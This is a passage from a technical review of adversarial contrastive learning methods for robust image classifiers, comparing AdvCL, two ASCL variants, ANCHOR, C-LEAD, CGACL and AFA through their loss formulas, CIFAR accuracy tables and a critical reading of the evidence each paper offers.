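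Fan and colleagues compared several choices of views, using a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a linear classifier fitted to clean images. The table shows percentage accuracy, with an attack budget of 8/255.

| Views in the contrastive loss | Clean | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|
| Two altered views, one attacked | 77.07 | 42.12 |
| Two altered views, both attacked | 73.12 | 42.48 |
| Both attacked views plus their clean versions | 74.22 | 43.51 |
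| Attacked original plus two clean altered views | 80.17 | 50.19 |
| The same plus the high-frequency view | 80.85 | 50.45 |

Perturbing the original picture accounts for nearly all of the improvement. The high-frequency view adds less than a point in either column.

Fan and colleagues also worried that an encoder trained only to tell pictures apart might not separate classes well enough. To address this without labels, they took a network already trained with SimCLR on ImageNet, computed its features for the CIFAR-10 images and grouped them with k-means, an algorithm that divides points into $k$ clusters around $k$ centres. The number of a picture's cluster, $c$, serves as its pseudo-label. The full AdvCL objective adds adversarial training on these pseudo-labels:

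$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_x \max_{\delta}\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{CL}}\big(t_1(x), t_2(x), x+\delta, x_h\big) \;+\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,c)} \max_{\delta}\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}(x+\delta, c).$$

The cross-entropy term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is averaged over five groupings, with between 2 and 500 clusters. The pseudo-labels raised accuracy under PGD-20 from 48.89% to 50.45% and clean accuracy from 77.73% to 80.85%. ImageNet isn't essential, because ten clusters from a SimCLR network trained on CIFAR-10 gave 50.10% under PGD-20 and 80.34% clean accuracy. The pseudo-labels affect only the cross-entropy term, so the contrastive term still treats every other picture as a negative, even when it belongs to the same cluster.

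### Fine-tuning modes

An encoder trained without labels still needs labels to become a classifier. Linear fine-tuning freezes the encoder and trains only a final layer, while full fine-tuning updates the whole network. Either can use clean images (standard fine-tuning) or adversarially perturbed images (adversarial fine-tuning), which gives four modes.

Standard full fine-tuning destroys the robustness learned earlier. Li, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial supervised contrastive learning*, fine-tuned their own encoder this way and got 92.06% accuracy on clean inputs but only 0.21% under attack. Adversarial full fine-tuning is ordinary adversarial training from a better starting point, so its results are weaker evidence about the contrastive stage. Standard linear fine-tuning is the most demanding test of the encoder, because any robustness must already be in the frozen features.

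Fan and colleagues compared AdvCL with two label-free methods from 2020, RoCL and ACL, and with an encoder from ordinary adversarial training. The table gives accuracy in per cent for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

| Encoder from | Standard linear: clean | PGD-20 | AutoAttack | Adversarial full: clean | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 79.77 | 44.40 | 42.22 | 79.86 | 49.89 | 46.19 |
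| RoCL | 79.90 | 39.54 | 28.38 | 81.01 | 51.35 | 47.88 |
| ACL | 77.88 | 42.87 | 39.13 | 82.19 | 52.82 | 49.27 |
| AdvCL | 80.85 | 50.45 | 42.57 | 83.62 | 52.77 | 49.77 |

With standard linear fine-tuning, AdvCL's accuracy is six points higher than that of adversarial training under PGD-20, but only 0.35 points higher under AutoAttack. Most of its advantage under PGD-20 therefore comes from images for which PGD-20 missed an adversarial example. RoCL's accuracy is 11 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD-20.

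After adversarial full fine-tuning, all three contrastive encoders beat adversarial training under AutoAttack, by 1.7 to 3.6 points. AdvCL is only half a point ahead of ACL. Label-free contrastive training seems to give a useful starting point, but much of the final robustness comes from the labelled stage that follows.

### False negatives under attack

The label-free loss pushes apart some images of the same class, known as false negatives. These do further harm in adversarial training because the attack uses the same loss. To raise the loss, the attack moves an image's embedding away from its positive and towards its negatives, weighting each negative by its share of the loss's denominator. The most similar negatives have the largest shares and often come from the same class, so the attack often moves the embedding towards other images of its own class.

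For example, an anchor might have 102 false negatives at similarity 0.7 and 920 true negatives at similarity 0.1. The false negatives make up 10% of the negatives, but they account for 27% of the attack's pull towards negatives at a temperature of 0.5 and 98% at a temperature of 0.1. Moving an embedding towards images of its own class rarely changes the predicted label, so the attack uses much of its perturbation budget on harmless changes, and the encoder learns to resist a weak attack.

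Adversarial positives can also cause trouble, because an attack may make one picture resemble another to the encoder. Pulling the original towards its perturbed copy can then pull it towards the other picture as well. Yu, Lou and colleagues (2022) call this "identity confusion" in *Adversarial Contrastive Learning via Asymmetric InfoNCE*, and propose treating adversarial copies as weaker positives, as hard negatives for other images, or as both.

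They also correct for false negatives without labels. If a fraction $\pi$ of the data belongs to the anchor's class, the distribution of all images is

$$p(x) = \pi\, p^+(x) + (1-\pi)\, p^-(x),$$

where $p^+$ describes the anchor's class and $p^-$ all other classes. Rearranging gives

$$p^-(x) = \frac{p(x) - \pi\, p^+(x)}{1-\pi}.$$

One can estimate $p$ from the whole batch and $p^+$ from the anchor's other views, then subtract the expected contribution of false negatives. This correction works on average but doesn't identify which images are false negatives.

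Labels identify exactly which images share an anchor's class, and SupCon treats these images and their adversarial copies as positives. But this reduces the weight of the anchor's own adversarial copy. In a batch of 512 CIFAR-10 images, each anchor has about a hundred positives, so that copy has a weight of only about 1% in the average over them. Some methods therefore add a separate loss on each clean-adversarial pair.

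### Li and colleagues: pre-training followed by fine-tuning

Two groups independently gave the name Adversarial Supervised Contrastive Learning (ASCL) to different methods. Li and colleagues pre-train an encoder, then freeze it and fit a linear classifier. Bui and colleagues, whose method came first, train the encoder and classifier together.

Li and colleagues first consider applying SupCon to pairs of images that are both cropped and attacked. They reject this for the same reason as Fan and colleagues, since the defence has to work on attacked originals. In their loss, the anchor is an ordinary altered view, and its positives are adversarial versions of unaltered images from its class:

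$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ASCL}} = \sum_{i} \frac{-1}{|P(i)|} \sum_{p \in P(i)} \log \frac{\exp(z_i \cdot z_p^{\text{adv}}/\tau)}{\sum_{a \neq i} \exp(z_i \cdot z_a/\tau)}.$$

Views of images from other classes are the negatives. The published formula omits the subscript $p$ on $z^{\text{adv}}$. Read literally, it would average the same term $|P(i)|$ times, so the anchor would have only one adversarial positive, presumably its own copy. The version above includes the subscript, which fits the paper's stated aim of bringing each class together.

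This loss is only one of three terms in pre-training:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta}\mathcal{L}_{\text{AT}} + 0.5\,\max_{\delta}\mathcal{L}_{\text{CL}} + 0.2\,\max_{\delta}\mathcal{L}_{\text{ASCL}}\Big].$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{AT}}$ is an ordinary adversarial training loss with labels, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CL}}$ is the label-free contrastive loss. PGD finds a separate perturbation for each term by maximising that term, so one of the three attacks maximises a supervised contrastive loss. The label-free term has a larger coefficient than the supervised contrastive term, so the method still includes the false negatives that labels could remove.

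After pre-training, Li and colleagues fit the linear layer with the TRADES loss. Their ablation on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 shows what each term contributes to accuracy, in per cent.

| Pre-training loss | Clean | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 79.74 | 40.51 | 36.74 |
| + label-free term | 76.97 | 48.10 | 42.52 |
| + supervised term | 81.50 | 48.09 | 42.46 |
| + both terms | 81.67 | 53.09 | 45.70 |

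The label-free and supervised terms, each added on its own, improve robustness by amounts within a tenth of a point of each other. Labels do improve clean accuracy, which is 4.5 points higher with the supervised term. If false negatives were the main obstacle to robustness, the supervised term should also have given clearly higher accuracy under attack.

Using both terms adds another three points under AutoAttack. Li and colleagues attribute this to the variety of attacks, because perturbations found with labels differ from those found without them. They report 48.09% accuracy under PGD-20 with label-based attacks, 50.93% with label-free attacks and 53.09% with both. But the figures for label-based attacks match those for the supervised term alone in the table above, so Li and colleagues may have changed the loss as well as the attack.

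The adversarial training baseline is weak. The same paper's main comparison lists 44.05% accuracy under PGD-20 for adversarial training, while Park and colleagues measured 49.18%, also with a ResNet-18. The gain from the contrastive terms would probably be smaller over a well-tuned baseline. TRADES reaches 51.41% under PGD-20 and 45.41% under AutoAttack. The full method is 1.7 and 0.3 points more accurate under these attacks, but its clean accuracy is half a point lower.

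How Li and colleagues' method compares with label-free methods depends on the fine-tuning mode. They list AdvCL at 43.52% under AutoAttack after adversarial linear fine-tuning, two points below their own result. Fan and colleagues reported 49.77% for AdvCL after adversarial full fine-tuning, four points above Li and colleagues' result. Li and colleagues found that full fine-tuning lowered their own encoder's accuracy under PGD-20 from 53.09% to 47.02%. They suggest that updating the whole network erases what it learned in pre-training.

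Their frozen encoder does seem to contain most of the robustness. Training its linear layer on clean images gave 52.38% under PGD-20, only 0.71 points less than training it on attacked ones. For ACL the difference was 14 points in their tests, although Fan and colleagues found one of only 2.5 points for the same method. (Another table in Li and colleagues' paper gives 50.45% for their own method with a standard linear layer. That figure and the clean accuracy beside it are identical to AdvCL's, so they may be a copying error.)

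The encoder also transfers well. Li and colleagues froze the CIFAR-10 encoder and fitted a new classifier for STL-10, a smaller labelled set of similar objects. Accuracy was 65.75% on clean images and 37.85% under attack, compared with 55.81% and 31.80% for ACL. They did not compare against AdvCL, for which Fan and colleagues had reported 63.73% and 35.80% on the same task.

Some of these methods work much better with separate batch normalisation layers for clean and adversarial images. Batch normalisation rescales a network's internal values using averages over the batch, and these averages differ between the two kinds of image. Sharing the layers reduced ACL's accuracy under attack from 52.11% to 35.60%, but reduced that of Li and colleagues' method only from 53.09% to 50.15%.

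### Bui and colleagues: one loss for the whole classifier

Bui, Le and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding and Achieving Efficient Robustness with Adversarial Supervised Contrastive Learning*, start by measuring an encoder's features. They divide the average cosine distance between images of the same class by the average distance between images of different classes, including adversarial copies in both averages. They call this ratio the relative intra-class divergence, or R-DIV. Its numerator grows with the cluster radius $r$ and the attack movement $s$, and its denominator grows with the class separation $D$, all distances introduced earlier.

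Bui and colleagues tracked this ratio during ordinary and adversarial training of a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10. They also varied the attack strength and compared the network with a ResNet-20. Robust accuracy was generally higher when the ratio was lower. Adversarial training made classes more compact but also moved them closer together. They concluded that reducing distances within classes isn't enough and that a contrastive loss could help by also pushing classes apart.

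The ratio ranks four of their ResNet-20 models in the correct order of robustness, but its size is only loosely related to how robust a model is. ADR is the group's earlier method for making features more compact. The selection rules for their ASCL are explained below.

| Training method | R-DIV | Accuracy under 250-step PGD, % |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 0.64 | 48.1 |
| ADR | 0.63 | 51.5 |
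| ASCL, all images | 0.49 | 52.7 |
| ASCL, selected images | 0.48 | 53.7 |

Moving from adversarial training to ADR changes the ratio by 0.01 and accuracy by 3.4 points. Moving from ADR to ASCL changes the ratio by 0.14 but accuracy by 1.2 points. The link with attack strength also follows partly from how attacks work, because a stronger attack moves more images towards other classes, which both raises the ratio and causes errors. The study gives a reason to try a contrastive loss but doesn't show that lowering the ratio causes robustness.

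Their method trains the classifier with three terms at once:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{AT}} + \lambda_{\text{SCL}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SCL}} + \lambda_{\text{VAT}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{VAT}}.$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{AT}}$ is the cross-entropy on each clean image plus the cross-entropy on its adversarial copy. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{VAT}}$ penalises the difference between the probabilities predicted for the two images, much like the second term of TRADES. By default, the contrastive term has weight 1 and the prediction penalty has weight 2.

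$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SCL}}$ is the SupCon loss with adversarial copies in place of the usual second views. Writing $x_j'$ for the adversarial copy of image $x_j$, the positives and negatives for a clean anchor $x_i$ are

$$P(i) = \{x_i'\} \cup \{x_j, x_j' : j \neq i,\; y_j = y_i\}, \qquad N(i) = \{x_j, x_j' : y_j \neq y_i\}.$$

Each adversarial copy also serves as an anchor, with its clean original among its positives. Bui and colleagues generate the copies with an ordinary ten-step PGD attack, whereas Li and colleagues attack the contrastive loss. Bui and colleagues apply the contrastive loss, at a temperature of 0.07, to the features that go directly into the final layer.

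That choice of layer avoids the risk that a projection head brings clean and attacked images together while the classifier's features stay apart. Bui and colleagues found that adding a linear head raised AutoAttack accuracy from 40.9% to 41.3%, while adding one with a hidden layer lowered it to 39.7%. They argue that a non-linear head can rearrange distances, so compact embeddings after the head needn't mean compact features before it. The results fit that argument, but each figure has a standard error of about 1.6 points because these AutoAttack tests used only 1,000 images.

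### Which positives and negatives to keep

Bui and colleagues doubt that every image in the batch is useful. Pushing a dog image away from a shark image may achieve little if the encoder already separates them easily. Two perturbed dog images may also be poor positives for each other if one is now classified as a cat and the other as a shark. They therefore use the classifier's current predictions to choose which pairs to include.

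| Rule | Positives kept | Negatives kept |
|---|---|---|
| Global | All same-class images | All other-class images |
| Hard | All same-class images | Those predicted as the anchor's true class |
| Soft | All same-class images | Those predicted as the anchor's predicted class |
| Leaked | Same-class images with the anchor's predicted class | Those predicted as the anchor's predicted class |

Suppose the anchor is a cat that the classifier recognises. Under the Leaked rule, its positives are the other cats that the classifier labels as cats, and its negatives are images of other things that the classifier mistakes for cats. If an attack makes the classifier label another cat as a dog, that cat stops being a positive for the anchor and becomes a negative for correctly recognised dogs. The anchor's own adversarial copy remains a positive whatever the classifier predicts for it.

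In a batch of 128 images and their 128 adversarial copies, the Global rule gives each anchor an average of 26.4 positives and 228.6 negatives. The Leaked rule starts with about 7.5 positives and 25 negatives. By the last epoch it uses 11.3 positives and 14.3 negatives, or 42.8% and 6.3% of the Global numbers. The Leaked rule therefore puts fewer pairs in the loss, but it probably saves little computation, because training still involves attacking every image in the batch and processing it with the network.

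The table compares the rules on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-20. Multi-targeted PGD attacks several wrong classes in turn, and accuracies are in per cent.

| Rule | Clean | PGD, 250 steps | Multi-targeted PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global | 76.4 | 52.7 | 40.4 | 40.9 |
| Hard | 75.5 | 53.1 | 41.0 | 41.3 |
| Soft | 75.5 | 53.4 | 40.6 | 40.4 |
| Leaked | 75.5 | 53.7 | 41.0 | 42.0 |

Leaked does best or ties for best under every attack, but its lead over Global is small. Its 1.1-point lead under AutoAttack amounts to 11 of the 1,000 test images, and its clean accuracy is 0.9 points lower. The experiment shows that most pairs can be removed without harming robustness, but it is less convincing as evidence that removing them improves robustness.

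Bui and colleagues also suggest that the Leaked rule helps because the contrastive loss becomes stronger as the set of positives grows during training. But their formula divides by the number of positives, so a larger set doesn't automatically give the loss more weight.

On CIFAR-10, the Leaked version beat TRADES by 1.8 points under 250-step PGD and by 5.7 under AutoAttack, with both using a ResNet-20. On CIFAR-100, it reached 31.9% under AutoAttack, compared with 25.7% for TRADES. The CIFAR-100 attack budget was only 0.01, about a third of the usual 8/255, so those figures aren't comparable with results at the larger budget.

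The contrastive term isn't the main source of the CIFAR-10 gain. Bui and colleagues also trained networks with different combinations of the three terms, and the table gives the AutoAttack accuracy of each in per cent. WideResNet-34-10 is a much larger network than the other two.

| Training loss | ResNet-20 | ResNet-18 | WideResNet-34-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 36.1 | 48.81 | 51.12 |
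| + contrastive term | 34.7 | 50.31 | 52.80 |
| + prediction penalty | 40.0 | 49.39 | 51.87 |
| + both | 42.0 (Leaked) | 49.66 | 52.53 |

For ResNet-20, the contrastive term alone slightly lowers robustness, and giving the term more weight lowers robustness further. The prediction penalty provides 3.9 of the 5.9 points gained by the complete method. For the larger networks, the contrastive term alone raises AutoAttack accuracy by about 1.6 points and does better than all three terms together. It also raises clean accuracy by 2.3 points for ResNet-18 and 2.8 for WideResNet.

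Bui and colleagues used a different optimiser for the larger networks and dropped the cross-entropy on clean images from their main runs. Either change, rather than the networks themselves, could explain why the effect of the contrastive term reverses. The larger-network results are the best evidence for the method, but WideResNet's accuracy under 250-step PGD fell by a point when they added the contrastive term, even though its AutoAttack accuracy rose. The WideResNet was also slightly less robust than the TRADES model on the RobustBench leaderboard (52.80% against 53.08%), though it was 2.8 points more accurate on clean images.

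*ANCHOR* (Bhattacharya, Bhattacharya and Chakraborty, 2025) largely follows Li and colleagues' set-up, with one altered view and one adversarial view per image, but multiplies each positive's term in the SupCon loss by a weight. The weight is larger for positives further from the anchor, and a schedule gradually increases this emphasis during training. This is almost the opposite of the Leaked rule, which tends to discard distant positives because the classifier often gives them a different label.

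With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, ANCHOR reached 54.10% accuracy under PGD-20 and 46.07% under AutoAttack, compared with 53.09% and 45.70% for Li and colleagues' method. Its clean accuracy was 0.27 points lower. Bhattacharya and colleagues copied the baseline results from the earlier paper and report no run of their own without the weights, so the gain of 0.37 points under AutoAttack could easily come from small differences in training. SupCon's gradient already gives distant positives more weight, so an explicit weight has less to add. Dropping distant positives and emphasising them both gave about one extra point under PGD, so neither result is good evidence for a particular way of treating them.

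### Recent methods without labels

Ghosh, Kumar and Sur (2025) return to the label-free loss in *C-LEAD*. Each picture has two adversarial positives, one made by PGD and one by the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for a small change that causes an error. All other pictures are negatives, including those of the same class. The method later uses labels to fit a linear layer to the frozen encoder. The attacks may also use labels, since both normally target a classifier trained with labels and the paper doesn't specify which loss they maximise here.

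A ResNet-50 trained with C-LEAD reportedly keeps a high accuracy of 68.67% on CIFAR-10 under PGD with a budget of about 8/255, but only 55.28% under the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single gradient step. PGD takes many steps and should do at least as much damage, so it was probably badly configured or failed to find a useful gradient. An undefended ResNet-50 also kept 15.59% accuracy under this PGD attack, whereas Park and colleagues' undefended cross-entropy network kept none under PGD-20. Ghosh and colleagues did not use AutoAttack, and their results don't show that the method is robust.

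A more promising approach uses clusters to choose the direction of the attack. Seo, Han and colleagues presented this method, CGACL, in *Cluster-Guided Adversarial Perturbations for Robust Contrastive Learning* at the WACV computer vision conference in 2026. They argue that attacks on the label-free loss are often ineffective because they depend on which images happen to share a batch. If many of those images are similar to the anchor, moving towards them does little damage.

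CGACL first trains an encoder with ordinary SimCLR on clean images. In the second stage, it groups the images' features with k-means at the start of each epoch. It then uses PGD to perturb each image so that its features move away from the centre of its own cluster and towards the centre of a distant one, and trains the encoder on the perturbed images. The attack uses the image's own cluster in place of its true class and the distant cluster in place of a wrong class.

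The clusters are much finer than the classes, with between 60 and 90 clusters, a number set by an automatic criterion, for CIFAR-10's ten classes. On average, 81% of the images in a cluster came from its most common class, compared with 91% when Seo and colleagues clustered features from supervised training. An image therefore shares its class with most of its near neighbours. An attack that pushes the image out of its cluster is less likely to use its perturbation budget moving it toward images of the same class than an attack that aims at similar images in the batch.

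The comparison of CGACL with earlier label-free methods used a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and standard linear fine-tuning. DeACL also separates clean contrastive training from adversarial training. DynACL-AIR++ was the strongest earlier method under AutoAttack. Training times are for one graphics card.

| Method | Clean, % | PGD-20 or similar, % | AutoAttack, % | Training time, hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
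| AdvCL | 80.85 | 50.45 | 42.57 | 85.8 |
| DeACL | 80.17 | 53.95 | 45.31 | 9.3 |
| DynACL-AIR++ | 81.86 | 49.01 | 47.12 | 72.6 |
| CGACL | 83.19 | 54.09 | 50.09 | 12.9 |

CGACL and DeACL performed almost equally under PGD, but CGACL was nearly five points better under AutoAttack. It also beat DeACL under AutoAttack on each of four datasets, with all six network designs that Seo and colleagues tried. Its AutoAttack result on CIFAR-10 had a standard deviation of only 0.01 points, so chance variation between runs doesn't explain the lead.

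The 50.09% is also more than four points above Li and colleagues' result with labels, for the same type of network and the same attack budget. The training recipes differ too much to attribute this gain to clusters alone. Still, it suggests that a robust encoder doesn't need exact class labels in its contrastive loss, especially since CGACL fits its linear classifier only to clean images. Even on CIFAR-100, where the most common class made up 43% of an average cluster, CGACL reached 23.12% under AutoAttack, against DeACL's 20.34%.

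## Generating attacks against the contrastive loss itself

Bui and colleagues generate perturbed images with an ordinary attack on the classifier and use the contrastive loss only to correct their embeddings. Adversarial Feature Alignment (AFA), which Park and colleagues posted as a preprint in February 2024, uses a supervised contrastive loss for both steps. AFA uses PGD to perturb each image so that its embedding moves away from its own class and toward others, then trains the encoder to move it back.

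Two groups had already used fully supervised contrastive learning in the min-max problem of adversarial training when Park and colleagues called AFA the first method to do so. In 2022, one of Li and colleagues' three attacks maximised a supervised contrastive loss. In 2023, Ghofrani and colleagues trained their robust SupCon encoders on images that five steps of PGD had perturbed to raise the SupCon loss. AFA's narrower contribution is to compare each attacked image only with clean ones.

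### One training step

AFA makes three views of every image in the batch: the original and two randomly altered copies. Let $z_a$ be the embedding of clean view $a$. The anchor is view $i$ with a perturbation $\delta_i$ added, and $z_i'$ is its embedding. Its positives $P'(i)$ are all the clean views with the same label, including the unperturbed view $i$ itself. The loss for this anchor is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{AFA},i} = -\frac{1}{|P'(i)|}\sum_{p \in P'(i)} \log \frac{\exp(z_i'\cdot z_p/\tau)}{\sum_{a}\exp(z_i'\cdot z_a/\tau)},$$

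where the sum in the denominator covers every clean view in the batch. This is the formula of Khosla and colleagues with one change: attacked embeddings appear only as anchors.

PGD then takes ten steps that increase the loss. Writing $q'_{ia}$ for the share of clean view $a$ in the denominator, the gradient with respect to the anchor's embedding is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{AFA},i}}{\partial z_i'} = \frac{1}{\tau}\left(\sum_a q'_{ia}\, z_a - \frac{1}{|P'(i)|}\sum_{p} z_p\right).$$

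The left-hand sum is an average of the clean batch, weighted towards the images most similar to the anchor. The right-hand sum is the plain average of the anchor's class. The attack therefore moves the embedding away from its class average and towards the clean images it already resembles. An ordinary training update then changes the weights of the encoder and projection head to lower the same loss, which pulls the attacked embedding back.

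The loss becomes more familiar when the clean classes have nearly collapsed. If each of the $C$ classes has $m$ clean views, all at the class centre $\mu_c$, then for an anchor of class $y$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{AFA},i} = \log m - \log\frac{\exp(z_i'\cdot\mu_y/\tau)}{\sum_{c}\exp(z_i'\cdot\mu_c/\tau)}.$$

Apart from the constant $\log m$, this is the cross-entropy loss of a classifier whose weights are the class centres. So when the clusters are tight, attacking the AFA loss is nearly the same as running ordinary PGD against a nearest-centre classifier. The main difference is that AFA's attack works on the output of the projection head, which the finished network doesn't use.

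The formula doesn't quite support Park and colleagues' claim that the worst-case example settles in the centre of another class. With ten equally spaced classes and their temperature of 0.5, the loss without its constant is 0.68 at the anchor's own centre, 2.90 at another class's centre and 4.43 at the point opposite its own centre. The attack therefore gains most by moving the example far from its own class, whether or not that brings it near another class's centre, although the pixel budget will usually stop it well short of both that centre and the opposite point.

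### Why the positives and negatives are clean

Suppose an attack moves one cat's embedding towards the dogs and another's towards the trucks. If these two attacked cats are positives for each other, the loss pulls each towards a point that may lie outside the cat cluster. Clean cats are better targets because the encoder already places them fairly well. Park and colleagues use a clean contrast set for this reason, and argue that earlier methods, which filled the set with attacked images, gave the anchor no reliable direction back to its class.

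A clean contrast set also changes the attack. If every image in the SupCon loss is adversarial, each one is an anchor in its own term and a positive or negative in all the others. PGD can then raise the total loss by pushing the embeddings of attacked cat images apart, even if they all remain recognisable as cats. With a clean contrast set, the embeddings of the clean cat images stay fixed during the attack, and each perturbation affects only its own anchor's term, unless batch normalisation links the images in a batch.

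Li and colleagues' loss uses a clean anchor and attacked positives, nearly the reverse of AFA's. Both losses pull an attacked image towards clean members of its class. AFA's denominator also pushes the attacked image directly away from other classes, but Li and colleagues' term does not, because it never compares the attacked image with them.

AFA does little to pull an attacked image toward its own clean original. If the batch size of 1,024 is the number of images, each anchor has about 310 clean positives on CIFAR-10, and only three of them come from the same image as the anchor.

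### Pre-training and joint training

In its basic version, AFA is a pre-training method:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\left[\lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_{\text{sup}} + \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}_{\text{AFA}}\right].$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sup}}$ is the SupCon loss on clean views, which keeps the targets well arranged. Park and colleagues set $\lambda_1 = 1$ and $\lambda_2 = 2$. Their implementation perturbs the original image and one augmented copy but leaves the other copy clean, so a third of the anchors aren't adversarial. After 400 epochs, they discard the projection head, freeze the encoder and train a linear classifier on PGD examples. They also tried adversarially fine-tuning the whole network, but found that this could damage the encoder.

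The joint version trains the encoder and classifier together by adding AFA to TRADES. Each step runs two attacks. One perturbs the altered views to raise the AFA loss, and the other perturbs the original images to change the classifier's predicted probabilities. The update then minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{joint}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{TRADES}} + 0.1\left(\lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_{\text{sup}} + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}_{\text{AFA}}\right).$$

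Park and colleagues chose the factor 0.1 because the AFA loss has much larger values than the TRADES loss. But part of the AFA loss is a constant that doesn't affect the gradient, since the loss, like SupCon, can't fall below the logarithm of the number of positives, which is 5.7 for 310 positives. The AFA loss may therefore have had less influence in joint training than its size suggested.

### Accuracy with a ResNet-18

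The table gives accuracy in per cent for the pre-training version of AFA and the main methods that Park and colleagues compared it with. AWP (adversarial weight perturbation) perturbs the network's weights as well as the images during training. Park and colleagues ran it only on CIFAR-10. A-InfoNCE is AdvCL with Yu and colleagues' changes to the positives and negatives.

| Test images | TRADES (penalty weight 6) | AWP | AdvCL | A-InfoNCE | AFA |
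|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clean | 80.84 | 80.40 | 80.24 | 83.78 | 91.01 |
| CIFAR-10, PGD-20 | 51.23 | 54.71 | 53.93 | 54.36 | 57.77 |
| CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | 40.03 | 49.57 | 41.08 | 41.32 | 52.05 |
| CIFAR-100, clean | 57.04 | – | 58.40 | 59.16 | 66.14 |
| CIFAR-100, PGD-20 | 28.25 | – | 29.86 | 30.47 | 29.97 |
| CIFAR-100, AutoAttack | 15.58 | – | 16.83 | 17.23 | 19.02 |

On CIFAR-10, AFA beats every other method in all three rows. Its clean accuracy is only 1.86 points below ordinary cross-entropy training, an unusually small drop for adversarial training. Under AutoAttack, it leads TRADES by 12 points but AWP by only 2.5, and other groups have measured higher accuracy for some of these baselines. On CIFAR-100, AFA's main advantage is clean accuracy. It leads A-InfoNCE by 1.8 points under AutoAttack but trails it by half a point under PGD-20.

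Park and colleagues also trained a larger ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100. AFA's accuracy under PGD rose from 29.97% to 41.28%, while A-InfoNCE and TRADES each gained a point or less. They suggest that the larger network suits the contrastive loss, which may be right, but they give no AutoAttack result for it, so part of the 11-point gain could be due to PGD being a weaker attack. On Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with a few broad classes, AFA beat TRADES by one point on clean images and by half a point under an attack with about a sixth of the usual budget.

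### Which parts of the loss matter

To test AFA's design, Park and colleagues trained the same ResNet-18 with two simpler combinations of SupCon and adversarial training. One adds the clean SupCon loss to cross-entropy on adversarial examples. The other uses the ordinary SupCon loss both to generate the attacks and to train the model, with only adversarial images in the batch. The table also includes a run with the AFA loss alone, from their comparison of different weights.

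| Training | CIFAR-10: clean | PGD-20 | CIFAR-100: clean | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean SupCon + adversarial cross-entropy | 84.46 | 41.42 | 57.45 | 22.42 |
| Ordinary SupCon, all images attacked | 87.60 | 43.04 | 59.25 | 28.74 |
| AFA loss alone | 90.94 | 54.07 | – | – |
| AFA loss + clean SupCon | 91.01 | 57.77 | 66.14 | 29.97 |

AFA differs from attacked SupCon in both its clean contrast set and its extra clean SupCon loss, and the run with the AFA loss alone helps to separate their effects. On CIFAR-10, switching to a clean contrast set accounts for 11 of the 14.7 points gained under PGD, and the clean SupCon loss adds the other 3.7. This is the best evidence for AFA's central idea. The evidence is weaker on CIFAR-100, where the complete method gains seven points of clean accuracy over attacked SupCon but only 1.2 points under PGD.

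The weights also matter a good deal. Accuracy under PGD was 53.48% when the two terms had equal weight, 57.77% when the AFA term had twice the weight, and 55.39% when it had four times the weight. It fell to 2.37% when the clean term had eight times the weight. Park and colleagues chose the two-to-one setting from this comparison and report a single figure for each setting, so the headline result probably overstates robustness a little.

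The choice of which views to perturb also made a large difference. $T_1$ and $T_2$ are random alterations, and the accuracies are percentages on CIFAR-10.

| Views used for each image | Clean | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|
| $T_1(x)$ attacked, $T_2(x)$ clean | 86.55 | 43.64 |
| $T_1(x)$ and $T_2(x)$ both attacked | 78.91 | 52.55 |
| $x$ attacked, $T_1(x)$ and $T_2(x)$ clean | 64.73 | 38.13 |
| $x$ and $T_1(x)$ attacked, $T_2(x)$ clean | 88.93 | 57.68 |

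The arrangement in the third row worked well for Fan and colleagues, but here it gives the worst result under attack. The share of attacked views seems to matter more for AFA than whether the attack starts from the original. The last row is supposed to be AFA's standard arrangement, but its clean accuracy is two points below the 91.01% in the main results. Park and colleagues don't explain the difference, and it is a reason to be wary of any two-point gap in their tables.

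### Feature distances after AFA training

AFA is meant to keep attacked images close to their own class and far from others, so its effect should show in the encoder's features. On CIFAR-10, Park and colleagues measured the distance between the closest pair from different classes and between the farthest pair within a class, as they had done for plain SupCon. Each cell gives the distance for clean test images, then for attacked ones.

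| Training | Closest pair from different classes | Farthest pair within a class |
|---|---|---|
| SupCon | 3.55 / 1.45 | 19.8 / 20.9 |
| AdvCL | 2.09 / 1.76 | 20.0 / 20.3 |
| A-InfoNCE | 1.79 / 1.53 | 19.8 / 20.5 |
| AFA | 3.67 / 3.26 | 18.1 / 19.0 |

An attack reduces the separation between classes by 59% for SupCon but by only 11% for AFA, which also has the most compact classes. AFA's output was also the least sensitive to input changes on CIFAR-10. The largest ratio of output change to pixel change found was 0.0036 for AFA, compared with 0.0089 for ordinary adversarial training. These results fit the claim that attacking the contrastive loss during training limits how far an attack can later move the features. But AFA is still far from meeting the alignment condition that inspired it, because its farthest pair within a class is five times as far apart as its closest pair from different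 classes.

AFA's results on CIFAR-100 are much less favourable. Its sensitivity there was 0.0623, higher than the 0.0493 of ordinary adversarial training. A nearest-neighbour classifier on AFA's features got only 35.65% of clean test images right, the lowest of the seven training methods compared on this network, although the AFA network itself got 66.14%. The cross-entropy network got 75.05%, and a nearest-neighbour classifier on its features got 74.53%. Alignment is meant to improve nearest-neighbour accuracy, so AFA's good clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 must have some other source.

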